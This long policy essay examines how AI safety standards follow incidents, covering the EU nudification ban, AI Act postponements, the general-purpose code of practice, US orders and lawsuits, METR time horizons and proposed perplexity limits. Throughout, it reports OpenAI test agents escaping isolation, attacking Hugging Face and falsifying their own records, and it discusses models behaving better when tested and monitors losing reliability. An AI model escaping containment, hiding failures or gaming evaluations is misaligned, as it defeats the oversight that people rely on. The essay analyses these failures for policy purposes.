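If an app's purpose is to create fake nude images of people without their consent, legislators do not need to know how it works. The harm is obvious from the output, and the remedy is to stop selling the app. Engineers do not have to find a cause, design a safer version, agree on a test or retrofit existing products. Few respectable companies will argue for keeping the app on sale.

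Grok is harder to deal with because it is a general chatbot with many lawful uses. The law therefore distinguishes between systems intended to produce the banned material and systems intended for something else. Nobody may sell the first kind or put it into service in the EU. A provider of the second kind breaks the law only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

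The rule for the second kind is a technical requirement, though a vague one. The EU requires chatbots to meet a standard very close to "reasonably safe", which NHTSA could not have required of a fuel tank. The European Parliament and Council consider safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing the material. They suggest training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse, but do not say how low the chance has to be.

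A testing laboratory could measure this by running a fixed set of requests, including attempts to get around the safeguards, and counting the failures. But a developer could then train its model on the published requests without making it much safer on other requests. The vague wording avoids this problem, and because it refers to the state of the art, it also becomes stricter as safeguards improve. UL's standard for GFCIs had no such flexibility when appliances began to leak current at higher frequencies. With vague wording, however, providers cannot be sure they comply until a regulator or court decides.

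The Commission's guidelines should eventually help. But they were still a draft when the ban began to apply, and the public can comment on them until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. So providers had to comply before they knew how the Commission would interpret the rule.

### Enforcing the ban

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, as Jarovsky points out, it is whichever is lower. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000, which may deter it less than losing its customers would.

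A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but European authorities may also find it hard to enforce the ban against these sites, because their operators can work from other countries and have less to lose than a large developer that does business openly in Europe.

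The Commission seems to have expected this. On the first day it used another law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding the apps. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission likewise warned shops as well as manufacturers about hoverboards. A shop or app store is usually easier to find than the maker of a bad product, and it can remove many products at once.

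### Europe's late standards for high-risk AI

The main part of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. The Act sets broad requirements for risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows those standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Without them, it has to work out what the law means in practice and persuade an assessor or regulator that it is right.

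In May 2023, a year before the Act was adopted, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects by the end of April 2025. Their committee missed that deadline. In October 2025, prEN 18286 became the first draft to reach public comment. It is a process standard because it covers quality management.

In July 2026 the legislators gave the late standards as one of the main reasons for postponing the duties. National governments had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment systems that the Act requires. The new dates are:

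| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is part of a product under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The time from the Commission's request to the first binding duties will therefore be at least four and a half years. That is much shorter than OSHA's average of nearly eight years, but the two figures are not quite comparable. OSHA's period ended with finished standards, while the European duties are due to apply on the new dates even if the committee is late again with its standards.

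The postponement has critics on both sides. A company that started preparing early has spent money that its competitors can now put off spending. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that Brussels has only bought itself time. People who support the Act's requirements can object that the public will go without the protection these provide for another year or more.

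Older systems can stay exempt even longer. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Massachusetts boiler rules also exempted boilers already in use, but they did not let manufacturers keep building new ones to the old design. AI developers change their products much more often than boiler makers did, so many of these exemptions may not last. But the exemptions also give companies a reason to delay significant changes, even ones that would make their systems safer.

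### Can any clause be traced to an incident?

Technical standards for high-risk AI probably can't be traced to particular accidents in the way that the butt joint can be traced to the boiler explosions in Brockton and Lynn. The European Parliament and Council describe the risks behind the high-risk requirements in general terms: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. Engineers on the standards committee start from those requirements rather than from the record of an accident.

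Earlier scandals may have influenced which uses count as high-risk. For example, the Dutch government resigned in January 2021 because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Three months later, the Commission proposed the Act, which lists decisions about public benefits among its high-risk uses. Such influence would explain why the law covers these systems but not what engineers have to do to make them safe.

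It is reasonable to write rules before an accident, and France regulated boilers without waiting for one of its own. But the committee then has less to test against. After the Armagh accident, Hutchinson could repeat the manoeuvre with a similar train and see whether the brake held. A committee writing a standard for "human oversight" in everything from hiring to medical equipment has no single failure to reproduce, so it will tend to specify a process.

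### The code of practice for general-purpose models

A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, and a code of practice published that July explains how to meet them. If developers of the most powerful models sign its safety chapter, they agree to assess several kinds of severe risk, including loss of control and cyberattacks, and to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. The code mostly sets process requirements. One weakness it shares with UL 4600, the safety-case standard for self-driving cars, is that developers have a large say in what counts as safe enough.

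The code covered the two risks most relevant to the Hugging Face attack a year before the attack, and OpenAI had signed the code. Either OpenAI did not follow it properly or its requirements were too weak. Nobody can tell which without seeing how OpenAI assessed the test beforehand.

Signing is voluntary. A developer can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, but does not get the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would give. The Commission used to have the power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU, which would have brought it closer to a binding standard. The amendment of July 2026 removed that power because the legislators thought formal approval unnecessary for codes with such limited legal effect.

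The duties behind the code, however, are binding, and breaking them has carried penalties since 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers took effect 22 days after the break-in at Hugging Face, but the date had been in the Act since 2024.

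The Commission has so far mostly asked questions. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

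An open letter to European leaders, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, calls on the Commission to go as far as removing models from the market if necessary. It also notes that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The ability to check may matter more than the size of the fines, because a regulator without it has to wait for an incident to show that a developer's figures were wrong.

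The Commission may also find that the law does not apply to these incidents. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption covers tests that a company runs before releasing a model. If they are right, the Commission could fine a developer for a dangerous product but not for a test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Insurers and certificates

If insurers can refuse to cover AI, they have less reason to inspect it than they had to inspect boilers and wiring. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion gives a company a reason to be careful, since the company will have to pay for any damage itself, but it does not specify what precautions to take.

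A few insurers now combine inspection with cover, as the Manchester boiler insurers did in the 1860s. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and offers insurance alongside audits against it. The boiler insurers could learn from thousands of similar boilers, but AI insurers have few past claims to work from, and a model can change several times in a year. Insurance would also have little effect on a developer that can afford to pay for its own accidents.

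Companies can also get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC published in December 2023. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risk. The certificate does not certify that any particular model is safe, though a customer may reasonably prefer a supplier that has it.

The industry relies on a small group of specialists to test the models themselves. Critics quoted by Johnson say that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they do not use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms know more about investigating break-ins, but probably less about why a model behaved as it did. New York's law on e-bike batteries avoids part of this dispute over who should do the testing by requiring certification from an accredited laboratory. Accrediting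 AI evaluators would require agreement on what a competent evaluation involves.

### Orders and lawsuits

A government can act faster without writing a requirement. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Lawfare reported in October. They were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to top models, and specifically disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to one analysis in Lawfare, the result was a licensing system in practice.

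The order to Anthropic was binding, but other developers could learn little from it. Cruise was operating under published permit rules when California suspended its permits in 2023. In early November 2026, by contrast, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. A developer that does not know what the government tests for cannot design its next model to pass. Secrecy may be justified for some tests, especially those involving weapons, but the government could still publish the result it expects models to achieve without revealing the test questions.

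Courts may define some requirements instead. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. To decide whether safeguards were adequate, a court needs something to compare them with. The October practices are an obvious choice, but they came out three months after the attack, so OpenAI can argue that it should not be judged by them. A developer whose agents escape in 2027 will find that harder to argue, even if the practices are still voluntary.

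In a much more ambitious lawsuit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits are asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November under California's laws on unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal. A judge may be reluctant to make such a large decision under a general consumer law. If the nonprofits did win, the court would stop development without specifying what would make the models safe.

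The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in October. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. When it settles cases about data breaches, it often requires the company to follow a written security programme and pay for outside assessments for many years. A similar settlement over AI incidents would create a binding process requirement without a new law, though only for the company that signed it. Competitors would probably still read it closely.

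The table compares these cases. In the first column, "none identified" means no clear evidence links the requirement to a particular incident.

| Incident | Requirement or action | Date | Who is bound | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack and other escapes, probably | Ten key practices, US | Published 16 October 2026 | Nobody | None |
| Grok images, probably | Nudification ban, EU | In force 27 July 2026, applied from 2 December 2026 | Providers and users of AI systems in the EU | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
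| None identified | Duties for high-risk AI, EU, with harmonised standards to support them | December 2027 and August 2028 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems; the standards stay voluntary | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| None identified | Duties for general-purpose models, EU, with a code of practice to support them | Applied from August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Developers of the models; the code covers only those who sign | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
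| None identified | Withdrawal of two models, US | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Anthropic | Penalties under export law |
| Hugging Face attack | California's lawsuit | Filed 16 November 2026 | OpenAI, if it loses or settles | For the court to decide |

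## Whether standards made after incidents can keep pace with AI

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and by early December no government had turned the lessons into a binding technical standard. Five months is short compared with most delays in other industries, but it may still be too long for AI. The models may change before a rule is in place, engineers may be unable to isolate a cause well enough to write a test for it, and an accident could be so large that nobody can learn from it.

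### How fast the models change

METR, which investigated the attack, also measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then fits a curve to each model's results to find the model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it would succeed half the time.

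In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's new, harder tasks, public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continues:

growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in one year and 1,024-fold in three. ASME took slightly longer than three years to produce its boiler code. At this rate, if a committee started work when models could handle 27-hour tasks and took three years to publish its standard, models would by then be able to handle tasks of about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

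That last figure is only an extrapolation. OSHA takes 93 months on average to issue a standard, and over that period the same formula gives a task that would take one person about 800,000 working years. It is hard to imagine what that task would be. The trend has to break down at some point, but nobody knows when.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons are much less certain, because they depend on how long people take to do the tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going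 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models intensively on such work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not have done so elsewhere. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's figures for its own research work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's figures.

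But progress could also speed up, so a standards committee would be unwise to count on a slowdown. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic in November and found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. The estimate was uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

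A time horizon measures capability, but danger also depends on factors such as what people let a model do and how well they contain it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could not have done so if their test had been properly isolated. Still, a model that can carry out longer tasks has more ways to get around a weak control, so safeguards that were adequate a year ago may not be adequate now.

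### Requirements that outlast a product

A standard can remain useful after the product changes. Britain's 1889 Act required brakes that come on automatically if the connection fails, and an engineer could still apply that to a train built today. The French formula for boiler walls went out of date much sooner. Like the brake rule, a rule that developers must keep records where agents cannot alter them would make as much sense for a model with a 27,000-hour horizon as for one with a 27-hour horizon. The same is true of most of the steps in IEC 62304, the medical software standard.

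Numerical thresholds tend to become outdated faster than other requirements. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. The law took effect only in January, and its threshold may already miss some of the models it was written for. The EU's threshold is lower, and the European Commission can change it without a new law, much as the Interstate Commerce Commission could raise the share of railway cars that needed power brakes.

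Tests can also become outdated. A GFCI trips in the same way in a laboratory and in a bathroom, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this problem to get worse as models improve. A committee might therefore need to replace its tests regularly even if the requirement stayed the same.

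### Quick repairs and withdrawals

American railroads spent twelve years installing positive train control, but an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can change every copy within days, as some carmakers do with software recalls. That could remove most of the time between a rule and its installation. It would not shorten the steps before the rule, which took 38 years for train control.

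A quick repair can also be the wrong one, like the repair OpenAI made to its test system days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Once people have downloaded an "open-weight" model to run on their own computers, nobody can recall it, because the developer has no control over the copies.

A regulator with the right powers can withdraw a model before any standard exists, as the US government did in June 2026. This gives people time to write a standard, but only if the danger comes from a model on sale. A ban on sales would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. The regulator also needs some kind of requirement for deciding when the model can return.

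### When nobody can isolate the cause

AECL corrected one of the Therac-25's faults by changing how the program set a single variable. A large AI model has no equivalent line of code to correct, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) calls this process less interpretable than ordinary software methods. A developer can train a model not to repeat a behaviour, but it is hard to show that the behaviour is gone or that nothing else has changed. Wei and Heim describe the investigation of AI incidents as still immature.

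Engineers can sometimes propose a safeguard without knowing what caused an accident, as the Hamilton clinic's consultant did when he recommended a separate sensor for the Therac-25's turntable. The equivalents for AI agents are barriers outside the model, such as cutting off internet access or withholding passwords the agents do not need. An inspector can test such a barrier by trying to get through it, without understanding the model. But an agent with no internet access cannot do much of the work customers want, so strict barriers are more practical in testing than in products.

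A legislature that acts before anyone understands the cause of an accident may require the wrong remedy. If Massachusetts had written the Hartford company's 1897 advice on boiler plates into law, manufacturers could have kept making lap joints and cited the law in their defence.

The same could happen with monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They are among the best tools developers have, and a rule requiring them would seem sensible in 2026. But Pachocki expects current methods of auditing models to become less reliable, and wants researchers to develop a successor to these monitors. A law that named today's method could leave developers maintaining it after it stopped working. An expiry date would force legislators to review the rule, but it would also give opponents a regular chance to end a good one.

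### Accidents nobody could learn from

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work against risks to human survival, because an error would leave no opportunity to learn. This objection applies however quickly standards are made after accidents, because a legislature cannot respond to an accident that ends its ability to act.

Some AI developers think such an accident is possible. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They write that even a well-designed system could be too far beyond human understanding to control, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Wei and Heim draw on "normal accident theory", which holds that severe accidents are inevitable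 over time in sufficiently complex systems. If the theory is right and a single accident could be irreversible, making each accident less likely to repeat is not enough.

The usual reply is that near misses can prompt new standards in place of disasters. Large accidents often begin the same way as small ones. For example, one of the Therac-25's faults had first shown up as blown fuses on an older machine. To escape human control permanently, AI agents would probably first have to get past the kind of isolation that failed at OpenAI, so preventing small escapes should also make a large one less likely.

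Learning from near misses works only if disasters are preceded by smaller failures that people can see. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records, and a more capable system might hide its failures better. The number of known near misses could then fall while the danger grew. People also have to act on what they see, and OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May. Learning from near misses will probably reduce disasters of familiar kinds, but it gives little reason to rule out a new kind.

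### Proof of safety before use

In nuclear power and aviation, regulators assess safety in advance as well as learning from past accidents. In the United States, a company has to submit a safety analysis and get a licence before it can operate a reactor, and a manufacturer has to get an aircraft's design certified before airlines can carry passengers in it. In both cases, the company has to show that its reactor or aircraft is safe enough, so the regulator can refuse permission without proving that it is dangerous.

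For large airliners, engineers have to show that a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They can't show this by testing alone. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, they can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour, so reaching one in a billion would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of individual parts and add backups that are unlikely to fail at the same time.

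That method transfers badly to AI. The numbers inside a model are not parts with known failure rates, and a second copy of a model is a poor backup because it has the same faults. Aviation has a similar problem with ordinary software and deals with it mostly through process requirements that get stricter as the possible harm increases.

Researchers disagree about how many other lessons from nuclear technology apply to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it can show which policies would not work for AI.

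Controls on scarce inputs may transfer from nuclear weapons to AI. Governments restrict the material needed for nuclear weapons, and several proposals in Hatz's review would restrict advanced computer chips in a similar way. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, studied the Manhattan Project and found that even its strict secrecy could not keep out Soviet spies. He concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it.

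Approval would also have to start before testing, because an AI model can cause harm while it is being tested, before anyone sells it. A reactor does not pose the same danger until it has fuel. To prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a regulator would have to approve the test conditions as well as the finished model.

Approval before use does not guarantee safety. The US aviation regulator let Boeing carry out much of the certification of its 737 MAX, which then crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An approval system can also delay useful products for years, and it requires some agreement on what evidence is good enough, which AI developers have only begun to discuss.

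### OpenAI and Anthropic discuss a limit

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, notes that his call left open how to measure the pace. On 22 November Pachocki proposed a measure called perplexity.

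Before developers train a model to follow instructions or solve problems, they train it to predict the next fragment of a text. Perplexity measures how well it does this. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, then over *N* fragments:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The figures below come from Pachocki's essay, and the last column is e^(−loss), a kind of average of the probabilities:

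| Loss | What Pachocki associates with it | Average probability of the right fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT | 37% |
| 0.76 | Models begin to solve open problems in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", which he cannot specify | 50–51% |

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree on "common limits", using perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November Altman and Brockman added that the limits could loosen as safeguards improved. They also said that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

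Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he thinks a limit on loss alone would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to get around. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference comes from later training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. If a limit covered only the earlier stage, developers would do more of the later training, which Kaplan warns could be more dangerous.

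Past progress supports him. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improve about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If other models behave similarly, a strict limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

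Comparing companies is harder still. Each tests its models on its own code, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more fragments than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 fragments and the other into 130, their average losses per fragment are 1.00 and 0.77. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff said such adjustments would be easy. Cheating would be harder to prevent, because a developer could make its model slightly worse at the test without making it much less capable.

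Unlike most safety standards, the proposal would set a limit before an accident happens, but that limit has no measured connection with harm. UL could set a trip time for GFCIs because researchers had measured how much current people and animals could survive. Nobody has comparable evidence that a loss of 0.71 is safe and 0.69 is not. A limit could still be useful if everyone had to stop and produce evidence on reaching it, and someone could check that they did. OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

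Other developers would also have to accept the limit. Hatz recounts that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology in the 1940s, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Competitors could similarly see a limit chosen by two of the leading AI companies as a way for those companies to preserve their lead.

### How to judge whether the method is working

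Whether standards are keeping pace may differ from one kind of failure to another, so it is best to judge them separately:

1. **Define a repeat.** Choose one kind of failure, such as agents reaching the internet from an isolated test, and decide what would count as the same failure happening again.
2. **Date the steps.** Record the first warning, the accident, the published cause, the first official recommendation, the binding rule and the completed installation. For the Hugging Face attack, the first four dates are late May, 11 July, 26 August and 16 October 2026. The last two are still blank.
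3. **Test new models.** Recreate the conditions of the original incident for each major new model, and check that the requirement still applies to it.
4. **Count repeats and near misses.** Divide them by the amount of use, for example per million agent runs, and record who discovered each one and how long that took.
5. **Inspect the remedy.** Count the systems on which it actually works, since many GFCIs had stopped working without their owners noticing.

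The results to look for should be fixed before anyone sees the data:

| What to check | Sign that it is working | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | The rate falls after installation, and falls more than at developers without the remedy | The failure recurs on systems that have the remedy |
| Near misses | Reports rise at first, then fall, and inspectors find few that developers missed | Reports are few, but inspectors find many in the logs |
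| Discovery | Developers find most failures themselves within days | Victims or journalists find them first |
| Requirement | It covers the newest models, and they behave in use as they did in the test | New models fall outside it, or pass the test and fail in use |
| Timing | The remedy is binding before the next serious repeat | A serious repeat happens while the remedy is only a recommendation |

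When accidents are rare, a year without one is weak evidence that a new standard works. If *k* repeats of an accident were expected at the past rate, and repeats happen independently, the probability of seeing none even if the standard had no effect is e^(−*k*). That is 37 percent when one repeat was expected and 5 percent when three were. An accident that has never happened has no past rate, so the evidence has to come from near misses, inspections and attempts to break the safeguards.
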